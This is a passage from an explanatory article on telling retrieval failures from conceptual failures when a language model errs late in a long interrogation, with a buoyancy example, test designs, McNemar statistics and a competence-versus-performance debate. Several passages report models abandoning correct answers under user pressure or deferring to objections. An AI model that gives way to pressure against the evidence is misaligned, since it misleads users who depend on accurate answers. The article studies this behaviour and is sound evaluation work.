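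The columns are hard to compare. Nemotron's loss on direct questions is clear, with its score falling from 15 out of 16 to 9 between about 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's loss is only two wrong answers out of 16. It got 15 right at each of the next three lengths and didn't miss more until about 190,000 tokens. The third row is out of date, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it can run with or without thinking. On direct questions, it first lost more than ten points at about 72,000 tokens, the same length as GLM-5.2.

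Some of the losses aren't retrieval failures. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, could usually recite the sums it failed to solve. The similar-text figures for open models come from tests that put the whole problem in the middle of the text, so losses should be smaller in real interrogations.

Thinking doesn't seem to protect models from that kind of confusion. Of the four newer open models, the three with thinking on lost 20, 32 and 56 points at 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems, while GLM-5.1, with thinking off, lost 36. The subject also matters. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 8 points on math problems among 8,000 tokens of worked solutions, but 22 on science questions in a text of the same length. Its predecessor lost only 6 on the science questions, so a newer model isn't always safer. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

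The table also doesn't show losses that are large enough to matter but too small for these tests to detect. For a strong model and a question that needs two statements, the crossover comes when the model misses 2.7% of statements. A perfect score on 16 questions can't rule out a miss rate that high, since even a model that misses 17% of statements has a 5% chance of finding all 16. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's miss rate is below the crossover would take about 110 questions without a miss.

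GPT-5 got all 240 direct questions right across the 15 lengths in Banerjee and colleagues' test, but those questions reused the same four hidden lines. Unlike the cork question, they also named what the model had to look for. If a model with c = 0.95 found 97% of the statements it needed for such questions, it would get about 11% of the two-statement questions wrong, and slightly more than half of those errors would be retrieval failures.

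## How can an examiner tell a retrieval failure from a conceptual one?

To find out why a model replies at turn 45 that the cork plug will rise, the examiner asks the question again under changed conditions and sees which change produces the right answer. Each check should start from a saved copy of the conversation as it stood just before the question, because a check made in the original conversation leaves hints for the next one.

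In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) chose factual questions that a model answered correctly when worded two different ways, then argued for a false answer until the model accepted it. They saved the conversation at that point and started several independent continuations from it.

Before changing anything, the examiner should repeat the question a few times. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes 18 flawed mechanics problems of one type that a model should reject. Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on seven of them between two runs, even though it rejected similar totals, nine in the first and eight in the second. If the examiner had altered the context between the runs, they might have attributed all seven changes to the alteration.

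### Asking the model to quote the earlier statement

The quickest check is to ask, "What did we agree about the block on the floor of the tank?" If the model repeats turn 17 accurately, the statement is still in the context and the model can find it when told what to look for. As with a needle test, the model may still have overlooked the statement when it answered the question about the plug. A harder check is to ask, "Which earlier statements bear on this question?" and have the model quote them. A model that passes only the first check can find the statement but doesn't look for it.

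A failed quotation is harder to interpret, because the software may have dropped or summarized the turn, or the model may have reworded it. Du and colleagues, who accepted only exact copies, point out that a failed recitation doesn't necessarily mean the model couldn't extract the evidence. In an interrogation, a paraphrase that keeps the condition about water underneath should count as a success.

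The request for a quotation belongs in its own branch because quoting can improve the answer that follows. Banerjee and colleagues found that requiring line citations raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. If the model quotes turn 17 and then answers the cork question correctly, quoting may have fixed the failure the examiner wanted to diagnose.

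A model may also quote a principle it can't use. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognize that they didn't. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026), a set of rules for questioning physics students, recommends asking a student who answers in textbook language to restate the answer without physics terms. Language models are good at rewording, so a new case such as the cork plug is a better test for them.

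### Putting the statements beside the question

In another branch, the examiner repeats the cork question at turn 45 with the principle and the qualification directly above it. If the model now answers correctly, it can apply both statements even with the whole transcript in its context. The original error is then unlikely to have come from a missing concept or from length alone, and more likely to have been a retrieval failure.

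One objection to restating a principle is that it hints that the principle matters. If a reminder that the fluid must reach the underside appears just above a question about a plug with air beneath it, the reminder nearly gives the answer away. The examiner also wanted to test whether the model would recognize that the qualification applies.

The examiner can control for this by restating irrelevant statements in a separate branch, such as that a floating ship displaces its own weight of water and that ice is less dense than water. If the model recovers there too, its recovery didn't depend on the content of the qualification. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models recognize but can't produce on demand, used a similar control to check whether any hint would have worked as well as the one it gave. A stricter test mixes the two relevant statements with four irrelevant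 ones in random order, so that the model still has to pick out the relevant ones.

The restated material should have the same heading and layout in every branch. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how models use earlier conversations, changing the heading above the same kind of material shifted models' use of remembered information by 10 to 14 points.

Restating the problem doesn't always fully repair a retrieval failure. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* added a copy of a math problem at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions. This raised MiMo-v2-Flash's score from 8% to 96%, the same as when the problem appeared only at the end. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0% to 84%, still 10 points below its score with the problem only at the end. The paper also warns that a copy at the end makes the problem more recent, more prominent and repeated, all at the same time.

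### Starting a fresh context

The examiner next asks the cork question in a new conversation that contains only the principle and the qualification. If the model still says the plug rises, either the failure is conceptual or the test is flawed, for example because the question is ambiguous or the grader is too strict. Dutta and colleagues looked at eight answers that one model gave in a fresh context and their grader marked wrong. Three contained the right answer in a full sentence, but the grader accepted only a short answer.

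The question also has to make sense on its own. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier turns. The two answers differed enough to change what the user would do in an estimated 44.7% of cases (weighted). When a summary of up to 160 words replaced the earlier turns, the figure was still 30.8%, even though the answers were on average as good as those based on the full conversation. The study generated each answer only once, so some of these differences might have appeared in a plain rerun. Still, restating premises in full is safer than summarizing them.

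A correct answer in the fresh context shows that the model can apply the concept when given the statements. It doesn't prove that the original error was a retrieval failure, because a fresh context also removes the model's own earlier errors and any pressure to agree with the examiner. Dutta and colleagues call it a "composite reset" for this reason. They separated some of its parts in 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had accepted a false answer.

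| What came before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the pressure | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The pressure lasted four turns at most, so there was little text to make the model lose track of the question. An examiner who saw only the jump from 16 to 41 could have mistaken the effect of the pressure for a retrieval failure. The team found no clear difference of this kind in the Qwen and DeepSeek models it tested.

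In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then either retract the argument or tell the model to ignore it. The study tested seven open models on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations. Retractions and instructions to ignore the argument restored the model's normal behavior in only two or three combinations, while deleting the turns that contained the argument restored it in all 14. An examiner therefore can't rely on retracting a misleading remark, or telling the model to ignore it, to undo its effect.

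Shnaidman also left the pressure in place and added reliable evidence, which raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. So if the model recovers in the previous check, when the qualification is restated next to the question, it may have missed turn 17 before, or it may have been following a mistaken suggestion that the restated text now outweighs.

Ordinary disagreement can also pressure a model into changing its answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer. Models were more likely to adopt the other answer when a user raised it as an objection than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Objections that included reasoning were more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion.

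This casts some doubt on turn 17, where the model accepted the qualification the examiner proposed, perhaps only out of deference. To check, the examiner can present the qualified and unqualified principles side by side in a new conversation, without saying who proposed either, and ask which is correct.

To test whether a wrong answer comes from a failure to retrieve earlier text or from earlier errors and pressure, the examiner can edit a copy of the long transcript. The examiner replaces the model's mistaken statements and their own leading remarks with neutral text of equal length, leaving the two key exchanges where they were. If this change alone corrects the answer, the replaced text caused the error.

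Retesting a question in a fresh context can discard genuine corrections along with errors. Dutta and colleagues tried asking a question again in fresh contexts whenever a model had changed its answer. Persistent false answers fell from 2 to 0 out of 200, but on a separate set of cases where the user had rightly corrected the model, correct answers fell from 163 to 0 out of 200 because the fresh contexts left out the corrections. A fresh test of the cork question that left out turn 17 would have the same flaw.

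### Adding filler and moving the exchange

To test length alone, the examiner starts a new conversation with unrelated exchanges that contain as many tokens as the original transcript. The examiner then puts the principle, the qualification and the cork question together at the end, so the model doesn't have to search for them. A wrong answer here and a right one in the short fresh context suggest a length failure. If the model answers correctly in both, length alone doesn't explain the original error. The filler should be ordinary conversation, since blank space can lower accuracy for reasons other than length.

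The filler should replace the old transcript, because adding it afterward can weaken the influence of earlier pressure. Dutta and colleagues tested 47 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had given in to ordinary disagreement. The model answered the question correctly 24 times when they asked immediately and 33 times when they asked after five neutral exchanges.

To test position, the examiner swaps the exchange containing the qualification, at turn 17, with one of similar length at turn 44. This keeps the total length the same and leaves only one copy of the qualification. The examiner should also try the qualification at turn 4, just after the principle, which is the earliest position where it makes sense. Words such as "that" must still refer to the right thing after each move.

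If the model does better with the exchange at turn 4 and at turn 44 than at turn 17, the exchange's position probably caused the failure. An improvement only at turn 44 is weaker evidence, because the topic discussed just before a question is a hint.

### Asking a question that needs only recall

The last check pairs the cork question with a question about only what the conversation established, such as "Did we agree that the principle holds only where fluid can reach the underside?" Veseli and colleagues used such pairs. The examiner can grade both answers the same way, whereas a request for a quotation needs a separate standard.

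The two questions should have different correct answers. Here the correct answer to the recall question is "yes" and the answer to whether the water will lift the plug is "no", so a model that always says "no" can't get both right. One correct yes-or-no answer proves little, since a guess is right half the time. The model might also know the qualification from training, so some recall questions should be about details found only in the transcript, such as which object the examiner used as an example.

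A wrong recall answer suggests that the model couldn't find turn 17. A right one has the same limit as a right quotation.

### From outcomes to diagnoses

The next table covers cases where a model repeatedly gives a wrong answer in the original transcript. "Restated" means the needed statements appear beside the question in the full transcript, and "moved" means the key exchange appears near the end.

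| Quotation or recall | Restated | Fresh context | After filler | Moved | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Retrieval failure |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | The model can find the statement but didn't look for it, or didn't see that it applied |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Length failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Earlier errors, pressure or similar statements in the transcript |
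| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Conceptual failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Conceptual failure, perhaps with a retrieval failure as well |

A model that quotes the statements correctly but answers wrongly in the long transcript, then answers correctly in a fresh context, may have a length failure. But three rows of the table share this pattern, so the examiner needs the other columns to confirm the diagnosis. If restating the statements in the long transcript corrects the answer, the model can evidently reason at that length, so the problem isn't a length failure.

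Results often won't match any row exactly. A model might answer correctly in 60% of runs with restated statements and 90% of runs in a fresh context, which suggests more than one cause. A wrong answer in every condition is the clearest case of a conceptual failure, provided the question is sound and the supplied statements are sufficient to answer it.

### Diagnosing the cork plug answer

Suppose the examiner runs each version of the cork test ten times and gets these invented results.

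| Condition | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original question, full transcript | 1 |
| "What did we agree about the block?" | 10 |
| "Quote the earlier statements that bear on this question" | 2 |
| Principle and qualification restated | 9 |
| Two irrelevant statements restated | 1 |
| Fresh context | 10 |
| After unrelated conversation of equal length | 9 |
| Turn 17 moved to turn 44 | 8 |

These results fit the second row of diagnoses. The model can find turn 17 when the examiner mentions the block, but seldom finds it when the question is about a plug. Restating irrelevant statements didn't help, so a reminder to look back wasn't enough.

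In the fresh context, the qualification still concerned a block in a tank, and the model correctly extended it to a plug in a bath all ten times. The model could see that the qualification applied, so the best explanation for its failure in the long interrogation is that it did not retrieve the qualification.

The model may instead have scored low because it was following its own earlier mistake. Suppose it had also said at turn 20 that anything lighter than water must rise. The examiner replaces that sentence with neutral text and asks again. If the score rises from 1 to 9, the model had been following its mistake. If the score stays at 1, the retrieval diagnosis still holds.

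If the model answered correctly once in ten tries after restatement, twice after filler and all ten times in the fresh context, the failure would be due to the length of the context. If it answered correctly only once in the fresh context, the failure would be conceptual. The examiner should then try a related case, such as a light plastic disc pressed flat against the floor of a pool, to find out whether the model lacks the idea or has misread this question.

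### Comparing forty follow-up questions

Running eight conditions ten times each is a lot of work for one question. An examiner with many questions can start with only the long transcript and the fresh context, then run the other checks on the questions whose answers differ.

The following results are also invented. An examiner asks 40 follow-up questions, each five times in the long transcript and five times in a fresh context that contains the statements needed to answer it. A question counts as correctly answered in a condition if at least three of the five answers are correct.

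| | Right in fresh context | Wrong in fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Right in long transcript | 21 | 2 |
| Wrong in long transcript | 12 | 5 |

The model gets 23 of the 40 questions right in the long transcript (57.5%) and 33 in fresh contexts (82.5%). To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the examiner can use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores the 26 questions with the same result in both conditions and considers only the 14 discordant pairs, the questions whose results differ. If the context made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b questions going one way and c the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

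p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

Here n = b + c, k is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) For 12 and 2, this gives

p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.013

A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 77 such experiments, so the fresh context probably helps. If the split were 11 to 3, p would be 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Changing just two results would produce that split, so the examiner should ask each question several times.

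The number of discordant pairs matters more than the number of questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only 20 items, of which eight changed in one direction and one in the other, and the formula gives p = 0.039. With five or fewer discordant pairs, p can't fall below 0.05 even if they all change in the same direction.

Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate questions. If the examiner entered all 200 pairs of answers and the split grew from 12 and 2 to 60 and 10, p would fall below one in a billion even though no questions had been added. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had the same problem, with 500 pairs of runs from only 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost.

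Questions from one transcript aren't fully independent. If ten of 40 questions depend on a statement in turn 17, overlooking that statement can produce ten discordant pairs. The examiner should spread the questions over different statements and, if possible, over several transcripts.

Running many comparisons also increases the risk of a false alarm. Under Holm's method, which Dutta and colleagues used, the examiner multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If 0.013 were the smallest of six, it would become 0.078 and no longer be significant. The examiner should therefore choose the main comparison in advance.

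McNemar's test shows that the fresh context helped but not why. To find the reason, the examiner repeats the 12 questions that the model answered correctly only in the fresh context, using the other conditions. The examiner chose these questions because the model failed them in the long transcript, so it may answer some correctly in a rerun by luck. The examiner therefore also needs to repeat them in the unchanged long transcript for comparison.

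Suppose none of the 12 comes right in the unchanged rerun. Restating the relevant statements repairs seven, and restating irrelevant ones repairs two of those seven. Of the five that restating doesn't repair, two are also wrong after filler. The examiner would then have these provisional diagnoses for the 17 questions that the model got wrong in the long transcript:

- five retrieval failures, repaired only by the relevant statements
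- two unclear cases, repaired by any reminder
- two length failures
- three errors caused by something else in the transcript
- five conceptual failures, wrong in the fresh context too

An examiner who had only the long transcript would have counted all 17 as gaps in the model's understanding. The exact division is uncertain because each group has so few questions, but the score from the long transcript clearly understates what the model can do.

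With many transcripts, an examiner can use a statistical model to separate some of these causes. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviors linked to delusions, used one to separate the effect of a longer context from that of similar behavior in the chatbot's earlier replies. An examiner could separate the effect of transcript length from that of the number of earlier errors in the same way.

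### Designing an interrogation that is easier to diagnose

An examiner who works in short blocks can skip many of these checks. After about ten turns, the examiner opens a new conversation and restates the agreed premises word for word, including some that the next questions won't need. The model then has little text to search and sees none of its earlier mistakes. However, short blocks can't show how well a model keeps track of a long argument, so an examiner who wants to measure that also needs at least one long conversation.

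The examiner should ask key questions both early and late. If the hard questions always come last, a falling score may reflect only their difficulty. The examiner can randomize the question order in one conversation and reverse it in another. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) gave models the same target questions with and without earlier turns. It also compared stating the task once at the start with repeating it, because models can lose track of the instructions as well as the evidence.

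The examiner should get a definite answer before discussing it, because any reaction may reveal the correct answer. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* requires a single prediction before any explanation and lets the agent ask once for a commitment if the student hedges. With a model, though, it is better to allow some reasoning before it commits, since demanding an immediate answer can itself cause errors.

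*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam system for students with a built-in safeguard against such leaks. The AI interviewer that talks to the student receives only guidance about the next question, while a hidden evaluator knows the goals and tracks progress. After reviewing transcripts, Challen and Zilles still saw a need to ensure that grading credited only the student's own ideas. By that rule, the model in the buoyancy interrogation gets no credit for the qualification at turn 17, which was the examiner's idea, but it would get credit for applying it to the plug.

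The examiner should save the complete input for every reply, including any available hidden instructions, along with the model version and all settings. Dutta and colleagues repeated 276 requests three times each within a single run and got identical outputs every time. But the same model scored 7 out of 46 on the full conversations in an earlier run and 16 out of 46 in the corrected one. The examiner should also turn off automatic summarizing and any memory that carries information over from other chats, because otherwise a "fresh" context may already contain the qualification.

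## Does losing track of a long conversation count against understanding?

Suppose the checks confirm that the model lost track of the qualification from turn 17 but applies it correctly as soon as it is repeated. One examiner may conclude that the model understands buoyancy and only forgot one statement. Another may reply that anyone who understood the argument would have remembered the qualification.

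### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with ordinary speech. Native speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim". They easily follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost if the sentence also mentions who fed the cat and who yelped at the barking. They know the grammar but can't hold the whole sentence in memory. By contrast, an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

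To tell whether an ability is missing or just hidden by some other limitation, psychologists remove the obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. When researchers showed them puppet shows, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they expected unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the ability was missing.

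Firestone wants researchers to compare people and machines with the same care. They can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, some image-recognition networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, make the seemingly bizarre mistake of confidently labeling a pattern of meaningless noise a "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

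### Tests that hide what a model knows

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea of task demands to language models. A task demand is a challenge in a test that is separate from the ability the test is supposed to measure. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems means the test also requires reading.

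They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the grammar test, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to each. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores, and some models scored barely above chance when asked directly. In three of the four abilities tested, the gap in scores between the more and less demanding versions shrank as models got larger.

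The exception was a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, though many people would say $3. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank checked only whether the model preferred the right answer to the tempting one. A model that knew nothing could pass half the time by guessing, but it would rarely write the right answer itself. So a gap between the two versions of these puzzles may partly reflect lucky guesses instead of hidden knowledge. The grammar test is better evidence because both of its versions offered two options.

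None of these tests used long transcripts, but Hu and Frank suggest that small models may struggle to keep using the result of a computation after intervening text, which is close to what the model has to do with turn 17.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the experiment with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

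Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test always shows a missing ability. Besides task demands, they describe two auxiliary factors that can make a model fail at something it can do. One is too little computation before answering, as when a student fails to solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. The other is interference from a different process in the same model. For example, some small networks had learned a general method for addition on a clock face, but previously memorized answers kept lowering their scores until further training removed those answers. The cork reply could have a similar cause if the textbook version of Archimedes' principle interferes with the qualified one.

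### The case for excusing a lost statement

A physics teacher who concedes a point early in a long discussion may forget it an hour later. We wouldn't conclude that the teacher doesn't understand buoyancy, especially if a reminder corrects the mistake. It seems unfair to judge a language model more harshly if a reminder corrects its mistake too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists context length, prompt format and output limits among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

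*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is right to discount such errors in people but not in models. Counting them against both would also be consistent, provided the conditions match. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. An examiner who expects perfect recall of 44 exchanges is setting a standard few people could meet.

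The comparison with the forgetful teacher is too generous to the model, though, because the teacher has to rely on memory, while the model receives the whole transcript again before every reply. A fairer comparison would be with a person who is handed the transcript, about 13,000 words or most of an hour's reading, and then asked about the cork plug. We would readily forgive them for overlooking turn 17 if they had to answer immediately, but less readily if they had time to look back through the pages. Similarly, the oversight is harder to excuse in a model that reasons at length before it answers.

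### The case against

According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, to understand a claim is to know what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Making a claim commits the speaker to it, and participants in a conversation keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to say. At turn 17 the model committed to the qualified principle. Its reply about the cork conflicts with that commitment, and the model didn't detect the conflict.

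Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies this standard to Claude Sonnet's answer about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On this view, a speaker who gives reasons can lose the right to a claim when it conflicts with another, and then has to repair or withdraw what they said. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, goes further and argues that current models don't follow rules but only conform to patterns that look like rules. But Brandom's ideas don't have to count against models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore his theory of meaning as a foundation for understanding how language models work.

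Brandom's account also allows for some forgetting. Speakers who forget a commitment they made in an argument are still bound by it, just as people are bound by a promise they forget. They should be judged by how they respond when someone points out that a later claim conflicts with it. The model should withdraw its answer about the cork, along with any other claim that rests on the same mistake, such as that everything lighter than water must rise. If it corrects only the sentence the examiner pointed to, it hasn't revised its commitments together. Since models often give way to objections even when they were right, the examiner should challenge some correct answers too.

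It is less clear whether understanding requires keeping track of a conversation without help. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) proposes three necessary conditions for understanding and leaves open whether persistence over time and self-correction under feedback are also necessary.

An examiner who restates the principle and its qualification also does part of the model's task, because picking those two exchanges out of 44 already takes some grasp of the physics. A student with pen and paper still has to decide what to write down, whereas this examiner acts more like a tutor who points to the right line.

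Millière and Rathkopf treat an obstacle as separate from the ability being tested if the failure arises in parts of the system that don't contribute to success when things go well. By that standard, the evidence from Wu and colleagues' experiment on retrieval heads is mixed, because disabling these heads did serious harm only when the model reasoned step by step. So retrieval looks separate from what a model needs for a quick answer, but it is part of how the model reasons in writing. That makes it harder to excuse a retrieval failure in the middle of a long argument as external to reasoning.

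### Can the excuse fail?

If an examiner blames every late error on lost text, no late answer can count against the claim that the model understands. Millière and Rathkopf's paper is open to this objection because it defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". Unless someone specifies those conditions beforehand, any failure can be blamed on conditions that weren't ideal. They accept that successes and failures are both only provisional evidence. Their most direct remedy is to look inside the model for the cause of a failure, but outsiders can't do that with the large commercial models.

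An excuse can be tested if it names a specific obstacle. If the model answered wrongly because it lost turn 17, it should answer correctly in a short context that contains turn 17, and we can check whether it does. In the invented example with 40 questions, the model got 17 wrong and missed five of those again in a fresh context, so lost text can't excuse those five errors.

Firestone gives a real case in which the usual excuses for a machine's failure don't apply. Nine image-recognition networks had to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. Poor visual acuity didn't cause the failure. Neither did a restrictive list of labels, since people and networks had the same two options. Ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance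 after a million. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, but admits that a gentler test might still reveal the ability.

That admission lets a defender replace each failed excuse with a new one. A dispute about analogies shows how to limit this. Models had matched people on letter-string puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The models' defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. This excuse is legitimate because it predicts that a model with such a tool will recover. If the model doesn't recover, its defenders should give up the excuse, and any replacement needs its own prediction. An examiner can prevent an endless series of excuses by listing the acceptable ones before the interrogation starts.

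Hu and Frank's results also suggest that if long transcripts keep models from showing what they know, the accuracy gap between short and long contexts should be largest in the weakest models. Du and colleagues' multiple-choice results fit this prediction, since blank space lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy far more than GPT-4o's. But this comparison involves only a few models, which differ in much more than size.

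### One concept or a long argument?

Whether the length of the conversation excuses the model also depends on what the examiner claims to be testing. If the claim is that the model understands why water doesn't lift a plug with air beneath it, length is an added demand, like the wording of an arithmetic problem. A correct answer in a short context then supports the claim, and losing turn 17 hardly counts against it. If the examiner instead claims that the model can sustain an argument over 45 turns, length is part of the difficulty, like larger numbers in a sum, and losing turn 17 is the kind of failure the test should detect.

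Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, consider a model competent only if it applies the same rule correctly to problems of every size, however they are worded. They gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the people at the two ends of the line. With four people, GPT-4.1 answered both of two equivalent wordings correctly 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, this fell to 56.8%, so the model failed their standard.

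This is nearly the reverse of Chomsky's view, in which a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their test can't distinguish faulty inference from faulty retrieval. Each person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, which is enough to answer the question. Some of the errors with 1,024 people may therefore come from failing to find a single statement rather than from misunderstanding "in front of".

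More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 handle longer lines of people, but its accuracy still dropped at the longest length. On the original wording, its accuracy averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort. With 2,048 people, high effort gave 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the equivalent wording. The team also changed how it presented the problems in the 2,048-person test, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

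*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failing enlarged versions of logic puzzles doesn't show that models don't think. It argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees, in people as well as in machines. This suggests measuring how long a model can sustain its reasoning, for example by the number of turns over which it reliably keeps its commitments consistent, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

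The result also depends on what help the model has. If it keeps its own notes, decides what to record and looks up the qualification when asked the cork question, the model and its notes together have sustained the argument. If the examiner has to supply the qualification, the model has shown only that it can apply a qualification it is given.
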